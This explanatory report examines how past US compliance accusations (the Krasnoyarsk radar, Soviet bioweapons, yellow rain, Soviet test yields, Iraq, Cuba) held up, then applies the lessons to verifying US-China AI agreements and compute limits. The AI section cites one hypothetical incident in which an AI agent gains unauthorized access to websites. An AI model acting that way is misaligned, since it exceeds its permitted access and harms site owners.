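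In early October, CNN reported that the United States and China had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News, reported that the discussions covered their weapons laboratories and that the United States was open to including test sites. One source said China had raised the idea, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association on October 9 that they had made no such proposal. A US official told CNN that Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping did not discuss visits when they met in September.

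On May 1, France, Britain and the United States also proposed talks among the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on better ways to monitor test sites and detect tests "of any yield". CNN reported that the US administration was also working on a way to verify that nobody was conducting low-yield tests, which it might share with the other four later in the year. It was unclear what equipment this would involve.

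Sensors close to Lop Nur would help with the weaknesses that NORSAR described, but only for future events. With several nearby stations, analysts could locate a small event and compare its waves from different directions. To investigate the 2020 event, inspectors would probably have to drill for radioactive debris and show that it was not left over from China's tests before 1996, since a tour of a weapons laboratory would not settle whether the event was a nuclear test.

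On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that China allegedly conducts. Scripps News gives its size as 16 tons and describes it as the second in a series that will last years.

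Yeaw's conversion equates 16 tons of conventional explosive with about 32 tons of nuclear yield. If the tunnel muffled the blast by a factor of 20 to 40, the blast would have looked like a coupled nuclear explosion of about 1 ton, a tenth of the apparent size of the 2020 event. Such experiments can help estimate the hit rate, which is how often sensors would detect a decoupled test. They would help less with the false alarm rate, because they cannot show how often an earthquake near Lop Nur would look like a decoupled test.

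The diplomacy soon became harder. The five powers met in New York in the week of October 5 but published nothing about what they discussed. On October 8, Yeaw argued at the UN that the treaty's monitoring system cannot verify a zero-yield ban. Several diplomatic observers called his presentation "confrontational", the Arms Control Association reports. In announcing the event, the US mission had called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". On October 16, Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee that deliberately smearing other countries as an excuse to resume testing would win no support (Zaobao's *China's Disarmament Ambassador* (2026)). Russia also rejects the accusations against it and says it will test if the United States does, according to Kommersant's *CTBTO Head Warned of a "Domino Effect"* (2026).

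Yeaw's criticism of the monitoring system is partly right. In August 2026 Floyd spoke of the need to build confidence about tests below 500 tons (CTBTO, 2026). But the treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which cannot take place until the United States, China and several other states ratify it. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia (Chernenko, 2026).

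On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR. Their declaration set no timetable or agenda (Lebanon24's *A Nuclear Pledge Brings Together Trump, Xi and Putin*), so it is unclear whether the three governments will discuss the testing allegations in that dialogue.

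## How past findings held up

Nobody outside government can yet settle whether China tested a nuclear device in 2020. Some older US charges are easier to judge because the accused government later confessed, lost power or let foreign scientists in. The Reagan administration made four of these charges against the Soviet Union in the first compliance report, in January 1984. Later evidence supported some of them much more strongly than others.

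### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. In mid-1983, US satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border, facing northeast across Siberia. Soviet officials said it would track satellites, a use the treaty allowed. The 1984 report called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and the 1985 edition dropped the qualifier.

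The charge depended partly on the radar's purpose, since the treaty banned a radar at that location for one use but permitted it for another. Analysts could infer the purpose from features visible by satellite, because the radar resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and covered a gap between them.

The Soviet Union let a congressional delegation and US government experts visit sites connected with the dispute. The United States told the Soviet government that there would be no new strategic weapons treaty until it corrected the violation. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar was "a clear violation", and the 1991 US report recorded that demolition had begun, according to Ford.

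This confirmed the legal charge but not a further suspicion in Washington that the radar was part of a secret nationwide missile defense. Later Soviet accounts describe it as an early-warning radar that planners put inland because building in the far north would have cost too much.

The case also shows that analysts can set the prior probability of a violation too low if they assume that no government would cheat visibly. According to Koch and colleagues, when the treaty was signed, US officials thought an illegal radar of this kind very unlikely because the United States was almost certain to detect it. Soviet leaders built one anyway because they expected a response they could tolerate.

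### The Soviet biological weapons program

The 1984 report accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons program and of helping to produce, transfer and use toxins. It made both charges in the same sentence, as Ford quotes it, and with the same certainty, but only the charge about the program was later confirmed.

Much of the public evidence for a Soviet biological weapons program came from Sverdlovsk, where an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the spring of 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. US agencies concluded that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. By 1988 the Soviet government was offering a few more details, but it still blamed the meat.

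Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran downwind from the laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Tissue samples kept by Russian pathologists showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Contaminated meat could not explain the downwind pattern or the inhaled spores.

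A leak still did not prove that the laboratory was making weapons. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the deaths, and a laboratory that tests vaccines might handle that much. Evidence of purpose came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the program's institutes. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large organization that worked on weapons under civilian cover. President Yeltsin also acknowledged the program in 1992 and said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

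The finding of an offensive program was therefore right, and if anything US analysts had underestimated the program. It employed tens of thousands of people, far more than outsiders had suspected in 1984.

### Yellow rain

The toxin charge concerned "yellow rain", a name for the yellow spots that refugees from Laos and Cambodia said had fallen from aircraft and made people ill. In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which a university laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain molds produce. The government later attributed more than 6,000 deaths in Laos to chemical and toxin attacks, and accused the Soviet Union of supplying the weapons.

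Later investigations undermined both the physical evidence and the refugees' accounts. Other laboratories, including those of the US Army and the British, French and Swedish governments, tested many more samples and did not find the toxins. A US government team in Thailand re-interviewed refugees between 1983 and 1985 and could not corroborate the accounts of attacks. Microscopic examination showed that the yellow spots were full of pollen.

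Meselson and several colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, recognized the spots as bee feces. Honeybees in Southeast Asia leave the nest in large numbers to defecate, and their droppings fall over a wide area as yellow spots. The researchers were caught in such a shower in Thailand in 1984. The pollen in the spots came from local plants, and its contents were missing, as they are after a bee has digested it. This counted against US officials' suggestion that the Soviet Union had added pollen to the toxin so that victims would inhale it more easily.

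The negative laboratory tests were also strong evidence against the charge. If a tenth of the samples had carried detectable toxin, the chance of 50 samples all testing negative would have been 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins might have broken down before testing. That might explain many of the negative results, but it would not explain why one laboratory still found toxins in old samples.

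The US government never formally withdrew the charge. Some researchers still think that the refugees' symptoms, and the testimony of a Lao pilot who said he had fired chemical rockets, point to real attacks with some agent. Such attacks are hard to rule out in a war fought in remote mountains. But the published physical evidence of toxins has not held up, and the remaining testimony alone would have justified a compliance concern at most.

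### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

The fourth charge from 1984 was that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. (A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Unlike the other charges, this one depended almost entirely on arithmetic. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which did technical research for Congress, notes that the U.S. government repeated the "likely violation" finding in March 1987.

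Seismologists start with the compressional wave, or *P wave*, which travels through the deep rock. They calculate a magnitude from its height on the recording:

mb = log(A / T) + B

Here A is the size of the ground motion, T is the time one wave takes to pass, and B corrects for distance. All logarithms in this section are to base 10. Analysts then convert the magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons. The constants that the US government used were classified, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a formula for large explosions based on Nevada tests with declassified yields:

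log Y = 1.25 × mb − 4.95

From the late 1970s, the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, the main test site in Kazakhstan, had magnitudes of about 6.2. The formula gives log Y = 7.75 − 4.95 = 2.80, or a yield of about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

That answer assumes that the rock under Kazakhstan carries P waves as the rock under Nevada does, and it doesn't. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep below the US test site absorbs much of the wave. Semipalatinsk lies on old, cold rock, which passes the wave on with little loss. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. Seismologists correct for this by subtracting a *bias*, b, from the Soviet magnitude:

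log Y = 1.25 × (mb − b) − 4.95

Each 0.1 of bias lowers the estimated yield by about a quarter. For a test of magnitude 6.2, the formula gives these results:

| Bias correction | Basis | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No correction | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | Value the US government adopted in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Analysis of the P wave's frequencies | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Surface waves and P-wave travel times | 173 kilotons |

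Evernden and Marsh write that the government chose a correction of 0.2 "by bureaucratic fiat" although evidence available at the time pointed to at least 0.4. The government later raised the correction several times after scientific panels repeatedly advised it to.

### How seismologists estimated the bias

Explosions also send out surface waves, which largely miss the hot rock under Nevada, so their size should depend on the explosion and not on the country where it took place. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from both P waves and surface waves. Without a bias correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times as large. Correcting for a bias of 0.45 divides the P-wave yields by about 3.7, which closes that gap, while correcting for a bias of 0.2 divides them by only 1.8.

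An explosion can release stress already built up in the rock, as a small earthquake would, and this can distort the surface waves. P-wave travel times provided a separate check, because waves that pass through hot rock arrive late as well as weak. Travel times also gave a bias of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

Estimates of Soviet missile warhead yields provided a non-seismic check on the bias. The CIA estimated that warheads the Soviet Union deployed in the mid-1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. If the bias was 0.2, the Soviet Union had tested almost no devices in that range before the treaty limit took effect, but had tested five of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead. If the bias was 0.35, those five tests were between 400 and 500 kilotons, within the CIA's range. The comparison was for Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic test site, and it assumes that the Soviet Union tested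 these warheads at full yield.

Jack Evernden had helped discover the bias in the early 1970s, so he was defending his own work. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union, also concluded that the seismic record was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Its director told Congress this in 1985, while the administration was still publishing the opposite finding.

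Using a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest Soviet tests after 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, slightly above the 150-kiloton limit. They suggested that local rock or small errors in the formula would explain the excess, but they had not shown this, and it was the weakest step in their argument. Lynn Sykes and colleagues, whose results the Office of Technology Assessment printed, calibrated the formula differently. They used a bias of only 0.35 and still found that the six largest tests averaged 150 kilotons. Both groups thought the government's correction was too small, but their averages differed by about 25 kilotons.

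### The error band around 150 kilotons

Yield estimates for a single explosion also vary, even with the right correction for bias. The Defense Department told the Senate in 1987 that its estimates had a "factor-of-two uncertainty", meaning the true yield would fall between half and twice the measured value 95 percent of the time. A test measured at 150 kilotons, the legal limit, could therefore have had a true yield between 75 and 300 kilotons.

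The Office of Technology Assessment called this description misleading because the ends of the range are improbable. If the Soviet Union exploded a 300-kiloton device, the chance that it would be measured at 150 kilotons or less was under 1 in 40. The chance that two such devices would both be measured that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was about 1 in 64,000. Half of all measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between about 118 and 190 kilotons.

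The same scatter produces false alarms. If the Soviet Union had tested 20 devices at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, there would have been a 92 percent chance of at least one being measured at 225 kilotons or more. An accuser who looked only at the largest reading would almost always find an apparent violation by a compliant state.

With one of the lower bias corrections, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to US tests, about the same number were also estimated above that level. The office suggested that it would take a measured yield of roughly 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely.

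Designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the treaty a year would be a cause for concern but not a violation. A true yield of 155 kilotons would therefore not necessarily have supported the charge.

### How the bias changes "likely violation"

The likelihood ratio shows how much depended on the correction. Suppose analysts want to know whether a magnitude 6.2 test had a true yield of 300 kilotons, the breach the Defense Department worried about, or 150 kilotons, the most the treaty allowed. Let x be the logarithm of the estimated yield. A factor-of-two uncertainty means that x scatters around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation, s, of about 0.15. The likelihood ratio is then:

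exp{ [ (x − log 150)² − (x − log 300)² ] / (2s²) }

With a bias of 0.2, the estimated yield is 355 kilotons, and its base-10 logarithm, x, is 2.55. This is 0.374 from log 150 and 0.073 from log 300, so the likelihood ratio is about 20 in favor of 300 kilotons. If analysts started with a 10 percent probability of a large breach, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds rise to about 20 to 9.

| Bias correction | Estimated yield | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a 300-kiloton test | Directive 203 term |
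|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 631 kilotons | 540 | 98% | Almost certain |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons | 20 | 68% | Likely |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons | 1.6 | 15% | Very unlikely |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons | 0.3 | 3% | Almost no chance |

With the government's 1977 correction, the result is "likely", the word the government used in public. The match is partly luck, because the 10 percent starting point is invented. But the starting point does not affect whether the signal is evidence for or against a 300-kiloton test. On this formula, the signal is evidence for one if the bias is below about 0.38 and against one if the bias is larger. Scientists' estimates of the bias ranged from 0.35 to 0.45, on both sides of that threshold.

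The calculation probably understates how much the bias mattered, because the factor of two already includes some allowance for doubt about the bias. If it included only random scatter, the likelihood ratios would be further from 1 in both directions.

A single measurement, however, can barely distinguish a small breach from compliance. At a bias of 0.45, the likelihood ratio for 175 versus 150 kilotons is only about 1.1.

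More tests would not have solved the problem either. Random errors tend to cancel out over many explosions, but the same bias affected every test at Semipalatinsk. If the correction was too small, all the estimates were too high, and five readings of 355 kilotons did no more to rule out that error than one.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued in 1984 that any bias correction was "at best an educated guess", but that analysts could compare Soviet tests with one another very accurately because they all shared the same bias. This was correct, and the comparison appeared to support the accusation against Moscow. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976 to 6.2 a few years later. By Evernden and Marsh's formula, that is a threefold increase in yield, regardless of the bias.

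The increase shows a violation only if the early tests were already near 150 kilotons. With a bias of 0.45, a magnitude of 5.8 corresponds to about 55 kilotons, so yields could triple and end up near the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a similar pattern had occurred at Semipalatinsk in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

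### The joint calibration explosions

The two governments could remove most of the doubt by measuring an explosion at Semipalatinsk directly. A US method called CORRTEX did this with an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. Seismologists can then compare that yield with the explosion's seismic magnitude and work out the bias.

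In 1987 the Soviet Union invited US scientists to make calibration measurements at its test site. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the argument that a government that had been cheating would never have made the offer, because the calibration would apply to old tests as well as new ones. The offer was some evidence of compliance, though a new leadership might also have been willing to expose its predecessors, as it was over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

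The joint experiments took place in August and September 1988, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, and scientists from each country measured the other's explosion on site. In 1989 Soviet scientists also published the yields of some older tests. A formula that US researchers later fitted to explosions of known yield, including some at Semipalatinsk, was:

mb = 4.48 + 0.79 × log Y

For a magnitude of 6.2, log Y is (6.2 − 4.48) / 0.79 = 2.18, which gives a yield of about 150 kilotons. The researchers also recalculated the magnitudes, so the match may be less exact. But the result suggests that the small excess in the 1987 calculation came from the formula, as Evernden and Marsh had guessed.

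The later evidence refutes the charge of large violations, which had made the finding politically important. Seismology cannot rule out that a few tests slightly exceeded the limit.

US policy may have influenced the standard of measurement as well as the finding. In 1974, US officials considered an uncertainty factor of about 2.5 good enough to verify the treaty. By 1987, the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, which CORRTEX could deliver. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people believed the administration had chosen the standard to fit the equipment.

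### Iraq's weapons in 2002

The best-known failure was an October 2002 US intelligence estimate, which policy officials then used to accuse Iraq of breaking UN disarmament resolutions. The intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and missiles with ranges beyond the UN limit. Most agencies also thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

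After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of inspectors, spent more than a year looking for the weapons. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, ended its nuclear program the same year and given up its biological program by the mid-1990s. Soldiers found chemical shells from before 1991, but no sign of new production. The group also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to restart some of these programs once sanctions ended.

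The agencies were right about the missiles, the claim that inspectors could test most directly. Early in 2003, UN inspectors found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, and Iraq began to destroy them.

A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the intelligence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments, or that the agencies had overstated them. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that they had been "dead wrong" about almost all of Iraq's weapons. The reviews traced the errors to particular pieces of evidence:

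- The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on about 100 reports from him but did not let US analysts question him before the war. He later admitted that he had lied.
- The nuclear judgment relied heavily on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for enriching uranium. Energy Department experts, who knew most about enrichment, thought that they were probably for rockets, and they were right.
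- Analysts treated the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Iraq had hidden weapons before 1991, and it had destroyed many of them without keeping records that could prove it.

The commission found no case in which officials had pressured analysts to change a judgment, but it did find that analysts worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubt. Policy pressure can influence a finding this way without any record of an order.

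A narrower charge against Iraq held up better. In November 2002 the UN Security Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations, citing in particular its failure to cooperate with inspectors. Iraq had in fact obstructed inspectors for years and given incomplete accounts of its old programs, so the finding about cooperation was true whether or not Iraq had a hidden stockpile. Koch and colleagues describe the case as one of "real and apparent violations".

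### Cuba's biological research

In May 2002 John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States believed Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Cuba had an advanced biotechnology industry and sold some of its products to countries hostile to the United States. Bolton offered no public evidence that any of this work was for weapons, and Cuba denied the accusation.

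State Department officials soon had to explain that an "effort" was less than a "program". In 2004 the intelligence agencies reassessed the evidence and found it unclear whether Cuba was doing any offensive biological weapons work. In its 2010 compliance report, the State Department wrote that available information did not indicate that Cuba's dual-use activities violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

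Nobody has inspected Cuba's laboratories to test the original charge, so it remains technically unresolved. But the government that made the charge stopped supporting it, without reporting any change in Cuba's conduct.

The evidence of pressure in this case is unusually direct. Bolton's Senate confirmation hearings in 2005 revealed that an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau had objected in early 2002 to Bolton's draft wording on Cuba. Bolton had berated the analyst and tried to have him moved to other work. The analyst kept his job, and the agencies did clear a version of the wording, so the episode does not prove that the pressure produced the error.

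### What went with error

The table compares the six cases on the features that critics of these findings most often blame.

| Case | One main source or method | Disputed measurement | Depended on inferred purpose | Suited US policy at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, satellite images | No | Partly | Yes | Confirmed |
| Soviet biological program | No | No | Yes | Yes | Confirmed |
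| Yellow rain | Yes, for the toxins | Yes | No | Yes | Toxin evidence refuted; wider charge unproven |
| Soviet test yields | Yes, seismology | Yes | No | Yes | Large breaches refuted; slight ones possible |
| Iraq, 2002 | Yes, for mobile laboratories | Yes, over the tubes | Yes | Yes | Stockpiles refuted; missiles confirmed |
| Cuba | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Unsupported and softened |

All six findings suited the administration that made them, so policy pressure cannot explain why some were right and others wrong. The Reagan administration had the same reasons to accuse the Soviet Union over the radar as over the yields, and it was right about the radar.

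Whether others could check the evidence mattered more than whether it came from a single source. The case against the radar relied on satellite images alone, but the Soviet Union never disputed where the radar stood or which way it faced. Curveball was also a single source, and US analysts could not interview him.

Disputed measurements were a more consistent sign of error. In all three cases where specialists disagreed about what a technical result meant, the accusers chose the more alarming interpretation and were wrong. Each time, government experts had objected before the charge was settled or while officials were still repeating it. Readers of the published findings would rarely have known about these objections, although the 1984 report hedged its charge on yields.

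In inferring purpose, US analysts were right about Soviet biological weapons and wrong about Iraq's. In both cases they reasoned from a past program and a habit of concealment. The public case for the current finding against Russia's biological program relies largely on the same reasoning, so past findings give it only limited support.

### Why these cases give no accuracy rate

The six charges are too few and too unrepresentative to show how often US findings are right. Two of the six were right, but even if they had been drawn at random from a long list of findings, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent. They are also famous cases rather than a random sample, and charges tend to become famous when they are spectacularly right or wrong. Historians don't write about routine findings, such as a missing data exchange, which are almost always correct.

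The count also depends on how the charges are divided. The 1984 sentence on Soviet biological weapons counts here as two charges, one right and one not. The Iraq estimate counts as one, although it was right about missiles and wrong about stockpiles.

It can also be easier to confirm a charge than to refute it. An official of the accused government can confirm one in a single speech, as Shevardnadze did, but refuting one can take an invasion, or years of laboratory work and access to a test site. Many false charges may therefore remain open indefinitely, as the one against Cuba does, and so may many true ones if the accused government never confesses.

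A list of accusations also leaves out violations that a government missed or was unsure about. In 1993, for example, the State Department could not assess press reports of a new Russian nerve agent. The reports were true, and Ford points out that they concerned what became known as *novichok*. The study by Koch and colleagues, by contrast, covers only states that had cheated, so it cannot show how often an accuser is wrong.

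## What would carry over to agreements on AI

The United States could accuse the Soviet Union over its radar because a treaty limited radars, and Iraq over its missiles because UN resolutions limited them. No binding treaty between the United States and China limits AI development. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, and leading US companies have made voluntary promises to the White House.

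### Talks without a rule to test

On September 25, 2026, after President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had already held a first round of talks.

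Neither announcement limits what either country may build. A government could be found to have failed to report an incident, but only if the two sides had first agreed on what counts as one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. A break-in that damaged nothing would fit Triolo's example but not Chan's description. Triolo added that both countries would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

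The alert channel between the U.S. and China was still under development in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The next session of the dialogue was due by November, but no public report appears to confirm that it took place.

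Trump and Xi came closer to a rule when they met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent described their understanding in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. If a general ordered an air raid and an AI system then picked the targets alone, the raid would violate the first version because no human took part in the AI's decisions, but it would comply with the second because a human launched the operation.

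The understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major military action. At most, the United States could judge China's *adherence* to this political commitment, and it would first have to establish what Xi promised.

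### The White House accord with companies

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

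The companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company that missed these dates would break a promise to the White House, but it would not put the United States in breach of an obligation to another country. China therefore could not base a compliance finding on the accord.

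The accord might still provide useful experience for a later treaty. Auditors could learn how often their tests miss a problem or raise a false alarm, although differences in their methods would make the results hard to combine. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

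### Which AI obligations would be easiest to prove

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, has drafted the sort of binding rules that a compliance finding could test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

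The ban would be strict enough to prohibit training a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was released in China in January 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit.

The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Nvidia's H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other provisions track newly made chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

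The table ranks the main types of obligation from easiest to hardest to prove. The ranking is an inference from the arms control cases and from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND.

| Obligation | What an accuser must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centers and admit inspectors | A missing declaration or a refused visit | Finding a site that nobody declared |
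| Register AI chips | An unregistered chip, or a registered one missing from its site | Chips sold before registration began, and smuggling |
| Keep only a few chips outside monitored sites | A larger cluster at an unmonitored site | A cluster just above the limit is easy to hide |
| Limit training compute | One run used more computation than the limit | Measuring the run and counting computation at other sites |
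| Avoid banned training methods | Which methods researchers used | Code is small, easy to copy and easy to delete |
| Do not work toward superintelligence | What the work was for, or what the system could do | Proof may come only when the system is nearly finished |

The first element to carry over is a duty to make declarations and admit inspectors, because a failure to cooperate is easy to prove, as it is in nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

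Registration helps only if the records show where the chips actually are. US authorities are already investigating possible smuggling of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Rules on owning chips are easier to check than rules on using them. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors checking a cap on ownership need only a declaration and confidence that it omits no large cluster. They must also find out what the declared chips were used for if the agreement limits training.

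MIRI's cap on unmonitored chips would make a secret banned training run slow, but it would hardly prevent a secret run that needed approval. Baker and colleagues use a top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for one H100. At half that speed, a cluster of 16 chips performs 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. It would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level for a banned run, but only about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level for a run that needs approval. Ten such clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks if they worked together without losing speed.

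Bans on methods are much harder to enforce because researchers can test a method in software without a large building. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They also suggest limiting medium-sized training runs to methods on an approved list, so that an accuser would only have to show that a method was not on the list, rather than that it was dangerous.

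A limit on training computation can lose its value even if violations are easy to prove. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10^24 FLOP would need about 4 × 10^22. A country could then build it without exceeding the limit, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

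Inspectors also lack some of the tools they would need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but physical inspections can often replace them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade checks based on chips and monitoring devices until the technology improves. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear.

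### Who would decide, and on what evidence

Under MIRI's proposal, the agreement would be governed by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. A technical body would coordinate verification, and both countries would gather their own evidence as well. Scher and colleagues write that parties must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction". On that wording, each government would decide how much proof is enough, as the United States does now. A two-member council could deadlock whenever one member accused the other, unless its voting rules prevented this.

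A related draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls itself illustrative and says its writers are "not well-versed in international law". In Article I, the parties commit to a dispute resolution process meant to minimize unnecessary "Protective Actions" against suspected threats. Trying to resolve disputes before acting makes sense because a mistaken action could do far more harm than a mistaken accusation.

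Baker and colleagues give more detail on what to do with inconclusive evidence. They list five responses, each more forceful than the one before:

- ask the other state for clarification;
- investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely;
- use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows;
- demand that some or all of the state's AI chips be turned off during the investigation;
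- impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability.

The list attaches no probability of a violation to any of its steps, so it has no standard of proof. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) left two related questions to future research: which decisions an international AI institution should make, and how to respond to confirmed non-compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for work on enforcement and for exercises in which experts try to evade the checks.

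### Which parts of the practice to copy

**AI agreements should separate legal doubt from factual doubt.** Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^23 to improve it. The total of 1.2 × 10^24 exceeds MIRI's limit if both stages count as one training run, but neither stage exceeds it alone. More inspections would not settle whether to count the stages together. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could decide that before anyone made an accusation. Arms control studies cited by Baker and colleagues support such commissions.

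**A grade for unresolved concerns would carry over.** AI inspectors would probably need it often, since some technical tests will turn up anomalies with innocent explanations. But the US practice of repeating a concern for decades would be dangerous when a training run can finish in months. An AI agreement could instead set a deadline for each unresolved concern, after which inspectors would either drop it or move to a more demanding check.

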